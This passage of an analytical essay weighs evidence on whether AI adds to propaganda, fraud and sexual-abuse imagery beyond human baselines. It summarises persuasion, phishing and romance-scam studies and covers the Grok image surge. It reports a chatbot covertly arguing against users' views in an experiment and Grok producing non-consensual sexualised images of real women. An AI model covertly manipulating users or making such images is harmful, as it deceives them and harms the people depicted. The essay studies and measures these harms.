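Whether AI increases propaganda's total effect depends on whether the extra articles bring in more readers. The human articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's by 19.1, or 83% as much. If a campaign switched to GPT-3 and published 2.4 times as many articles, matching the increase at DC Weekly, the total effect would roughly double (2.4 × 0.83 ≈ 2) as long as each article got as many readers as before. If the extra articles only divided up the same readers, the total effect would fall by 17%.

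Goldstein and colleagues ran their survey in December 2021, and both studies used GPT-3, so they are outdated as evidence of what models can do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Their experiments covered nearly 19,000 typed conversations, most of them about British policy. Ordinary people shifted their partners' agreement by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and professional canvassers shifted it by 6.9. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, shifted it by 8.3. The AI models shifted it by about 13.

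Models also did better than canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. After talking to a model or a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

The claim that AI merely matches people is therefore out of date for written conversation. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, its lead over the best-coached debaters vanished. Persuasion seemed to depend on how many checkable claims a speaker fitted into the conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, while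 even the coached debaters made fewer than five. A model's arguments may well be no better than a good debater's, but an unrestricted model can still be more persuasive by making far more of them.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. So one conversation long before an election would do little, and a propagandist would have to persuade people repeatedly.

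Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, which openly tried to persuade some of them in one conversation at the end.

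The single open conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a more precise measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one.

The covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation partly because they rarely reached anyone. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for those users roughly doubles the covert effect, but it is still only about a fifth of the open one. A passing remark during a chat about household bills is also weaker than a sustained argument. The timing favoured the open conversation too, because the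 researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade.

Velez and colleagues had no human persuaders in their experiment, so it cannot show whether AI is better or worse than people at covert persuasion. It does show that little of a model's persuasive ability may turn into influence when nobody has asked for an argument. Even this restrained effort had a drawback for the chatbot's maker, since users in the covert group found the chatbot more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

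The researchers give reasons why their experiment might overstate or understate the risk. People's views on basic income should be easy to change, so the researchers would expect smaller effects in a heated election. But a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, and even a small shift could decide a close vote. The experiment also imitates a company that steers its own chatbot. A government with fake social media accounts can reach people where they already argue about politics, though strangers there are easy to ignore.

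In the autumn of 2026, several writers drew a similar distinction between AI's ability to persuade and its influence, including Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* and Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to such a persuasive technology, we should be able to see it working, and found no evidence that it was. This is a fair argument against very large effects, but an effect of a point or so would be lost among everything else that moves an election.

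### The American midterms of November 2026

By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI on a scale that the studies of 2024 could not have captured. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 such adverts worth over $137 million by October. The project thought this total was almost certainly too low.

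That comes to about $620,000 for each advert. If filming an advert would have cost $50,000, making it with AI for nothing would have saved only about 7% of the total. For advertising, at least, the main expense was getting people to see the advert, as the sceptics had said.

The 3,000-fold rise measures how widely campaigns adopted AI, and most of the AI-generated adverts may have replaced others that campaigns would have run anyway. Groups affiliated with the Republicans paid for 90% of the AI-generated adverts, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. That result doesn't show what effect the adverts had, because the Republicans might have lost by more or by less without them.

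The rise and fall of election fraud rumours fits the argument about demand. *After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring organisation Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts spreading reports of power cuts and faulty machines at polling stations on election day and suggesting sabotage. The rumours subsided after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The people spreading them still had the same AI tools the next day, so a signal from a politician they trusted is a better explanation for the change than a shortage of material.

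*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Those who did may have ended up better informed about fraud. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says that every chatbot his team tested disputed every election conspiracy theory, even when the testers pressed it. But his team also got AI tools to produce convincing fake evidence of fraud, and an estimate of AI's total effect would have to include both the corrections and the fakes.

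As of early December, nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the midterms. AI has probably helped at least one state-linked operation publish more, and it can out-argue people who agree to talk with it. But so far there is no good evidence that it has greatly increased the total effect of propaganda on voters.

### How to find out whether reach or production is the limit

The two accounts predict different changes in readership when a propaganda operation adopts AI. If production had limited the operation, its total readership should rise along with its output. If reach had limited it, total readership should hardly change as output rises, so the number of readers per article should fall. Wack and colleagues had the date of adoption and a nearly complete record of output, so to test these predictions they mainly lacked the number of readers.

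A better study would follow many operations and compare those that adopted AI with those that had not yet. Suppose monthly readership rises from 1 million to 1.5 million at the sites that adopted AI, and from 1 million to 1.2 million at the others because an election is approaching. AI would then account for about 300,000 of the first group's extra readings, and the election for the other 200,000. If the first group had doubled its output, the 30% gain from AI would mean that production had been one limit on readership but not the only one.

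AI companies close the accounts of propagandists they detect, and social media platforms remove fake profiles, so researchers could also compare how each loss affects an operation's readership. If readership drops when operators lose their AI model but keep their profiles, production matters. Reach matters more if readership drops only when they lose the profiles. Testing the loss of the model works only if the operators don't switch to an open model straight away.

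AI companies and platforms each hold part of the records needed to answer this question. An AI company can see when an operation starts using its model, and the platforms know how many people saw the posts. They would have to share these records with independent researchers, who would also need to remove automated readers from the count.

The answer may change as propagandists find ways to use AI for reach as well. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that some outlets had published them. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy, but these operatives used it to write well enough to get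 past editors, which gave their stories the readers and reputation of outlets that people already trusted. Governments planted stories in newspapers long before AI, but they needed a capable writer for each invented reporter.

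## Has AI made fraud worse than people already made it?

A fraudster needs only one person to believe a message, whereas a planted news story has to compete for readers, and convincing one of them changes very little. Each fraud victim is a separate loss, so doubling the number of victims roughly doubles the harm. The conversation is also private, so fact-checkers don't see it and other readers can't post a correction.

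Fraud can also take more labour than propaganda. A propagandist can write one post for a million readers, but some of the most costly frauds take weeks of conversation with one person at a time. Investment scams, many of which begin as an online friendship or romance, cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025, more than any other type of online crime, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). If a shortage of patient, fluent workers limits how many people a gang can defraud, language models may add more to fraud than they have added to propaganda.

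### Why scammers wrote absurd letters

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley asked why fraudsters who offer a share of a fortune still use a story that most people find comical. He answered that the letter costs almost nothing to send, but dealing with each reply takes time. Fraudsters waste most of that time on people who reply and then see through the fraud, and an absurd letter puts these people off at the start.

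Suppose a fraudster can send either a plausible letter or an absurd one to 100,000 people, and takes $2,000 from each victim.

| Letter | Replies | Victims | Profit if a reply costs $50 to handle | Profit if it costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$30,000 | $19,000 |
| Absurd | 50 | 5 | $7,500 | $9,950 |

If each reply costs the scammer $50, only the absurd letter is worth sending. Once the cost falls below about $10.50, the plausible letter earns more, and the number of victims doubles from five to ten. The added victims are people the absurd letter would have put off. Cheaper conversation can therefore change who gets defrauded as well as how many people do.

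Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the absurd letters because they can't write better ones, and rarely catch anyone, while a few better letters make most of the money. If the absurdity serves to filter out skeptical readers, scammers should keep it until talking to victims takes little effort. If it comes from a lack of skill, they should have dropped it as soon as a free chatbot could write their letters.

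### Phishing emails by people and by models

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to its recipient. Researchers have tested AI on phishing because they can send harmless imitations and count the clicks. Three experiments compared models with human specialists.

| Experiment | People | Clicked on ordinary phishing | Clicked on AI emails | Clicked on specialists' emails |
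|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 2026 | 7,741 | about 4% | 10% | 24% |

Heiding led the first two studies. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 did much worse than emails that people wrote using a set of psychological guidelines. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the gap had closed. The researchers recruited students and other people with university ties, told them to expect marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. For one group, an AI system looked up each person online and wrote to them about their work. For another, a person could correct the system's drafts, which raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%.

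The 2024 tie between AI and experts is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because with about 25 people in each group, chance could hide a true gap of more than 20 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a separate one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same click rates from the same 101 people, so it is not a replication.

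In the largest of the three experiments, phishing emails written by a person got more than twice the click rate of those written by language models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent both kinds to the staff of a German university as part of its security training. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, using the same public information as the models. But the team chose small models that criminals could run on their own computers, out of sight of any AI company, and the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. The team therefore treats its figure for AI as a lower bound.

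Criminals might prefer the models even at a 10% click rate, because the same money buys many more emails. The team produced 4,010 AI emails for about $120. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage in Heiding and colleagues' cost estimates, $120 would pay for about 190 emails written by a specialist. If the click rates held, the AI emails would draw about 400 clicks and the specialist's about 45.

### What happens after the click

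Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profit from these emails. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which averages $136. On these assumptions, an email from either an expert or the AI system brings in about $1.70. An expert's email takes half an hour to research and write, which costs $2.74 at the Russian wage, so it loses about a dollar. An AI email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of somebody's time, and makes a profit of nearly $1.60. As with the $4 message in the earlier example, a fraud that would have lost money becomes profitable.

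The payment rate is the weakest part of the estimate. The team had no credible figure for crime, so it borrowed one from legitimate marketing. It also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and acknowledges that its profit estimates are probably too high as a result. If a criminal spent half an hour on everyone who clicked, the cost would be about $1.47 per email sent, and almost all the profit would disappear. Herley's problem applies here too, because cheaper emails lead to much more theft only if the work after the click is also cheap.

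Two other experiments had no human fraudsters for comparison, so they can't show whether AI is more effective than people. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system that made phone calls got sensitive information from 52% of 240 participants, and from a third of those given the strongest warning. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed AI-written emails to 180 American workers who knew the emails were fake. Each added layer of personal detail raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Czybik and colleagues found something similar. Their models lost the telling details when paraphrasing longer profiles, and the people with the most information online were the least likely to click on an AI email.

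None of the phishing studies published in 2026 tested a leading model of that year. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Czybik and colleagues used small open models. Newer models have beaten elite debaters in typed conversation, so they would probably write better phishing emails than the tested models, but that is an inference from a different task.

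### A week with a stranger

Conversation matters most in romance-baiting, where a stranger builds trust over weeks and persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people write much of the chat. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could take over the trust-building.

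In one study, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so when the AI asked, and four did when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

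A gap of six people is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners also lacked the experience of real scammers, who do this work for months under threat of punishment. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most people ignore a stranger's message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would outdo a professional scammer.

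The team learned more about displacement from interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, largely by following scripts. The other 13% handled the final persuasion, the money and the technology. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked labour still cost less than AI.

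Replacing workers with AI saves much less for a gang that pays them little or nothing than for a firm that pays its writers. A reader of *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of Heiding and colleagues' experiment, was puzzled not to have heard of scammers fully exploiting the method. The smaller saving may also help explain why. The researchers replied that it was only a matter of time before scammers did so, and AI prices have kept falling since.

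If AI replaces the workers, the gangs may traffic fewer people, but this wouldn't reduce the number of fraud victims. That number would rise only if the senior specialists, whom the gangs trust with the final stage, could handle more victims. AI has probably begun to add some victims already, because ChatGPT lets workers approach people in Arabic, Spanish or Italian without knowing the language.

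### What the American figures count

Experiments can't show how much fraud AI has added outside the laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), Americans reported $20.9 billion in online crime losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, up 26% from 2024, and fraud made up 85% of those losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

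SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum. That may well be true for fraud in which AI played some part, since victims rarely know whether a person or a chatbot wrote to them. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that AI-related complaints accounted for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%, although every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described daily use. But some complaints may mention AI only because the victim invested in a fake AI company.

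But AI may have added less than $893 million in fraud, because some or all of that amount may have replaced fraud that people would have committed by older means.

The rise in total losses is no better a measure of AI's effect, because fraud was growing quickly long before ChatGPT. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* puts reported losses at about $1 billion in 2015 and $16.6 billion in 2024, which is average growth of 37% a year. ChatGPT was widely available for only the last two of those nine years, and complaints had already jumped during the Covid-19 pandemic. Three simple assumptions about 2025 give very different answers.

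| Assumption about 2025 without AI | Losses without AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Losses would have stayed at the 2024 level | $16.6 billion | +$4.3 billion |
| Only the losses labelled as AI would have been avoided | $20.0 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| Losses would have kept growing at the 2015–2024 rate | $22.7 billion | −$1.8 billion |

The last row shows that the rise in 2025 was not unusual by earlier standards. It is not evidence that AI prevented fraud, since no crime can grow by 37% a year forever. The first row is not a safe basis for conclusions about AI's effect either, because fraudsters were already using AI in 2024. PPC Land notes that the FBI had not previously counted AI-related complaints, so they can't be compared with the year before.

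Phishing complaints fell from around 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while models got much better at writing phishing emails. People may have stopped reporting phishing. Francia and colleagues point out that official and industry reports measure phishing too differently to show whether it is becoming more targeted.

### The British figures

British banks record the frauds they confirm, so their figures depend less on which victims complain. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, puts losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%, and cases at 4.06 million, up 11%. Tennant attributes the growth largely to criminals' use of AI in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*. But UK Finance sorts cases by the type of scam and payment, not by whether AI was involved, so its totals cannot support that claim.

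British losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick the victim into sending the money, do not support the claim that AI has made fraud worse. According to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, these losses fell by 5% to £459.7 million in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. They rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, but that was still slightly below the £583.2 million that City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* gives for 2021. Comparable data start in 2020, so they cover only three years before ChatGPT's first full year, and the pandemic affected all three.

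In 2025, losses to romance, investment and purchase scams were the highest on record, while losses to criminals who impersonated a bank, the police or a company's chief executive fell to record lows. The fall is surprising because cloned voices and fluent writing should help impersonators most. UK Finance attributes it to fraud prevention and better-informed customers, so AI may have made these frauds easier to attempt while banks made them harder to complete.

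Criminals in both countries can use the same models, so AI alone is unlikely to explain why reported losses rose by 26% in the United States and 4% in Britain. Part of the gap comes from how each country counts. British payment firms also have a strong incentive to stop scams, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud. Victims got back 88% of the eligible money in the first 18 months, according to the regulator of British payment systems (PSR, 2026).

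### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers linked to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is more than a third of the fraud losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The theft involved deceiving people, though it was not a typical fraud. According to Binance's account, as summarised in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), the hackers spent months on fake job interviews, tampered with a software tool for developers and took over some of the company's internal AI tools.

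Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded that AI is making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He later said that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026). Without a figure for earlier years, that rate doesn't show whether hacks have become more frequent. Roberts predicts in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (2026) that AI will soon turbocharge such thefts.

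The security executive Ori Segal disagreed about this theft in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the only new thing was that the victim had AI, and that the hackers didn't need AI for the other steps. Fake job interviews and tampered software are old methods. Zhao may still be right about hacking in general, but he founded the company that just lost $6.3 billion, so he has an obvious reason to talk about AI instead of the company's security.

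The dispute is partly about which counterfactual to use. The theft might have gone ahead in much the same way if the hackers had had no AI of their own. If Binance had not given its employees AI tools, the hackers would have lost one route to the money, though after months of preparation they might have found another. Most uplift studies give a model to the attacker, so they would miss harm that comes through the victim's own AI. Investigators with access to Binance's records could check whether the hackers could already move the money before they took over the AI tools, in which case the tools added little.

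### Displacement, addition or both?

The evidence suggests that AI has both replaced older methods of fraud and led to additional fraud, though the replacement is much better documented. Scam compounds use ChatGPT for work that their staff already did with scripts and translation software. AI has probably added fraud wherever high costs or a foreign language used to protect people, and the phishing experiments show that tailored emails no longer have to be expensive. But nobody has yet measured AI's contribution separately from the other causes of fraud, so claims that it is behind most of the recent rise are unproven.

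Prices in criminal markets could help show whether AI has increased fraud. If AI takes over writing and translation, gangs should pay less for both, whether or not they defraud more people. If they defraud more people, they will need more mule accounts, stolen identities and other things a model can't supply, and the prices of those should rise. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that a social media profile with identity papers cost $70 to $100, and one survivor said a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. Researchers could track such prices over several years, though they would have to allow for police raids, which also raise prices by reducing supply.

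The number of scam attempts per victim should rise if AI adds harm mainly by letting fraudsters contact more people, and fall if it does so mainly by making them more convincing. The fraud detection company BioCatch, writing in UK Finance's report, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by about a third, from roughly 186,000 in 2024 (calculated from the 20% fall given in Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*) to 248,070. Attempts per victim therefore rose by about a fifth. This is consistent with fraudsters contacting more people, but the ratio would also rise if banks blocked more payments, and the two counts cover different sets of banks.

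Banks' records are the most promising source of evidence. British victims made about 438,300 claims for authorised fraud in 18 months, and the records behind them could show the date and size of each payment and where the scammer first contacted the victim. Researchers could use them to compare countries by language. Scammers could write to people in English long before ChatGPT, but few knew Finnish or Hungarian. If AI has added much fraud, losses since 2023 should have grown faster in Finland and Hungary than in English-speaking countries with similar protections. If they grew at the same rate, fraudsters probably used AI mostly to do what they were already doing.

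## Does the comparison work for pornography and sexual abuse imagery?

Unlike fraud, pornography doesn't always have a victim. The word covers fiction and pictures that consenting adults make for other adults, sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, and records of child abuse. People made all three before AI, but the harm done in making them differed so much that each needs its own baseline.

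| Material | How people made it before AI | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Consensual adult material | Writing, drawing and filming adult performers | Sometimes the performers |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Hidden cameras, leaked private pictures, photo editing | The person shown |
| Child sexual abuse material | Mostly by recording the abuse of a child, sometimes by editing pictures | The child |

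### Consensual adult material

Filming pornography can harm the people who perform in it. A producer may press them into acts they had not agreed to, and the footage can circulate for decades. If viewers switched to AI images of adults who don't exist, fewer people would run these risks, and the marginal risk of the AI system could be negative. This is the most favourable case for displacement in the dispute, but it applies less well to text. A novelist who writes an erotic story faces none of these dangers, so a language model that writes one protects performers only if the reader would otherwise have watched a film.

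There is little direct evidence that AI displaces filmed pornography. On the streaming service Deezer, AI music seems to have added to other uploads instead of displacing them, so a large amount of AI material doesn't necessarily reduce what people make. But many musicians upload songs for little or no money, whereas a pornography studio has to pay its performers and will film less if its income falls. Displacement therefore seems more likely in pornography than in music.

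How much harm AI-generated pornography would prevent depends on which producers lose customers. Suppose careful producers film 700 scenes a year and coerce a performer in 1% of them, while careless producers film 300 and coerce a performer in 10%, for a total of 37 cases. If AI replaces 300 scenes, taken from each group in proportion to its output, the total falls to about 26. If it replaces only the careful producers' scenes, because those cost more to make, the total falls to 34.

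Performers who do this work willingly would also lose income. Some might then accept jobs they would once have refused, a harm that would not be reflected in a count of scenes. AI systems can also copy a particular performer. Such material falls outside this category, because a performer's consent to appear in one film does not extend to a synthetic one.

The effects on viewers are a separate matter, and the evidence about them predates AI. Kendall (2006), in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, found that reported rape fell more in American states where internet access grew faster, and suggested that pornography was a substitute for sexual violence. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) pooled 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were more likely to have been sexually aggressive. Neither result establishes a cause, because internet access changes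 much besides pornography, and aggressive people may seek out more pornography. The comparison with human-made material depends on whether AI changes how much pornography people watch or what kind, which these studies cannot show.

### From photo editing to one click

Before image generators, people made fake sexual images of real people by editing photos by hand. Kapoor and colleagues already judged in 2024 that open image generators added considerable risk, and the tools have since become much easier to use.

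*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that making such an image used to take, even with AI: finding a capable tool, obtaining a picture of the target, generating the new image in private and publishing it elsewhere. Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, reduced these to one step. A user could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would edit the picture and publish the result in the same conversation.

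Dedicated "nudifier" websites take only a little more effort to use. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that the first few images are free and signing up takes only an email address. For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), reporters tested ten such sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using a real person's picture. No site rejected the photograph because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free. The ten most popular sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026.

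The harm from fake sexual images doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Hugh Zhang's 2019 argument that society coped with Photoshop because everyone knows photographs can be faked therefore offers little reassurance here. Everybody who saw Grok's pictures in the conversation could see that Grok had made them, and the women in them still demanded their removal. Unlike a propagandist, the maker doesn't need a large audience to do harm. A picture that reaches 20 classmates may be enough to drive a girl out of school.

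### The Grok surge

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, whose company owns X and Grok, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before this and over 4.4 million in the nine days after. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, also included men and children and estimated about three million sexualised images, more than 23,000 of them of children.

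People could not have done this by hand. If one edit takes half an hour, 1.8 million edits would have taken 12,500 editors working eight hours a day for all nine days. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

These estimates are based on how the pictures looked, not on whether the people in them had consented, so they include some that people requested of themselves. They also include many pictures of women in swimwear, which are less invasive than nudes. But even if only one in 20 of the pictures counted showed a real woman against her will, Grok made 90,000 such images in nine days.

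X announced tighter rules in January, but the practice continued. Fontana and colleagues collected a sample of about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated a picture in roughly 50,000 of those they could analyse. A model flagged suspicious cases and a person checked each one, which left 1,526 conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person shown. The other 1,469 make up 2.9% of the conversations with pictures.

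The share of sexualised images probably fell between January and March, but the estimates of 41% and 3% can't show by how much because they measured different things. The January estimate covered any sexualised picture of a woman, while the March estimate, by Fontana and colleagues, counted only conversations with an explicit request.

Fontana and colleagues judged that 80.9% of the people depicted were feminine-presenting, and 86% of the conversations had a single target. They put the share of private individuals at 22.7%, but this figure is unreliable because the model that sorted people into roles was right only 52% of the time.

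Politicians are targets too. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 50 include eight members, all women, for whom the team found manipulated images still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudifier next to the member's biography or portrait. Those pages encourage visitors to make an image, but they don't prove that anyone has.

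Schoolchildren both make these images and appear in them. When Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them and 2% admitted to having made one (*Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, 2025). The second figure may be lower because one maker can target several people and because makers have an obvious reason to lie. Without a similar survey from the Photoshop era, we can't tell from these figures whether making such images has become more common.

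### Would the makers have acted without the tool?

The Grok episode is the clearest test so far of the objection that people could already do what AI does. Although people already had the ability, almost none of them had used it.

Publicity explains the surge better than cost does. xAI had already introduced Grok's image editing in December, and using it did not become cheaper on New Year's Eve. But millions of people then learned about it, many of them from Grok's owner.

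On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. Anyone put off by a subscription fee would be unlikely to spend an evening learning to use Photoshop. The fee may not explain the whole fall, because the craze may have been fading and governments had begun investigations. Some users may also have moved to Grok's own app and website, which still allowed sexual content in private. Even so, the fall suggests that the elasticity is high, at least among casual users.

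Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 people. Of these, 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for a fifth. Somebody who makes dozens of these images would probably have found another tool. The 669 people with a single case are more likely to have made an image only because the tool was readily available. Some of them may have made other images that the sample missed, so the true number of one-time users is probably smaller.

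The answer also depends on the baseline. By 2026 few people would have used Photoshop instead of Grok, because nudifier sites were easy to find. Suppose that of 100 people who asked Grok for such an image, five would otherwise have edited one by hand, 35 would have used a nudifier and 60 would have done nothing. AI tools together then account for 95 of the 100 images compared with a world without AI, and Grok accounts for 60 compared with a world that already had the other AI tools. On either baseline most of the harm is additional, and the remaining images may also do more harm on Grok than elsewhere, because Grok published them where the woman and her followers would see them.

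### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its analysts dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports in 2025, up 7% from 291,730 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Realistic AI-generated material appeared in 491 reports, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Reports with recognised AI material therefore made up under 0.2% of confirmed reports and about 1.5% of the year's increase.

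The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The headline rise of more than 26,000% in AI videos is accurate, but it starts from only 13 videos. The charity's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* lists 63,682 confirmed criminal videos in all, so AI videos were equivalent to about 5% of that total.

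The AI videos were also more extreme. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, notes that 65% fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos.

All these figures count only what analysts found and recognised. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a legal summary of the charity's research, warns that AI material is now often hard to tell from records of real abuse. The true share of AI material may therefore be higher.

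#### The displacement argument in court

Defenders of synthetic material have argued that it could replace the real kind. The United States Supreme Court considered this possibility in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned sexual images that appeared to show a minor, including images made entirely by computer. One of the government's arguments was that virtual and real images belonged to the same market, so virtual images encouraged trade in real ones. The Court found this implausible, reasoning that if the two were indistinguishable, virtual images would drive real ones off the market, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children when they could make the same images by computer.

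The Court struck down the ban mainly because earlier law was based on the harm to children in producing the images, and a wholly virtual image involved no child. It did not rule on a separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, because nobody had challenged it. The Court did note that such pictures affect the interests of real children. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law against computer images indistinguishable from real ones.

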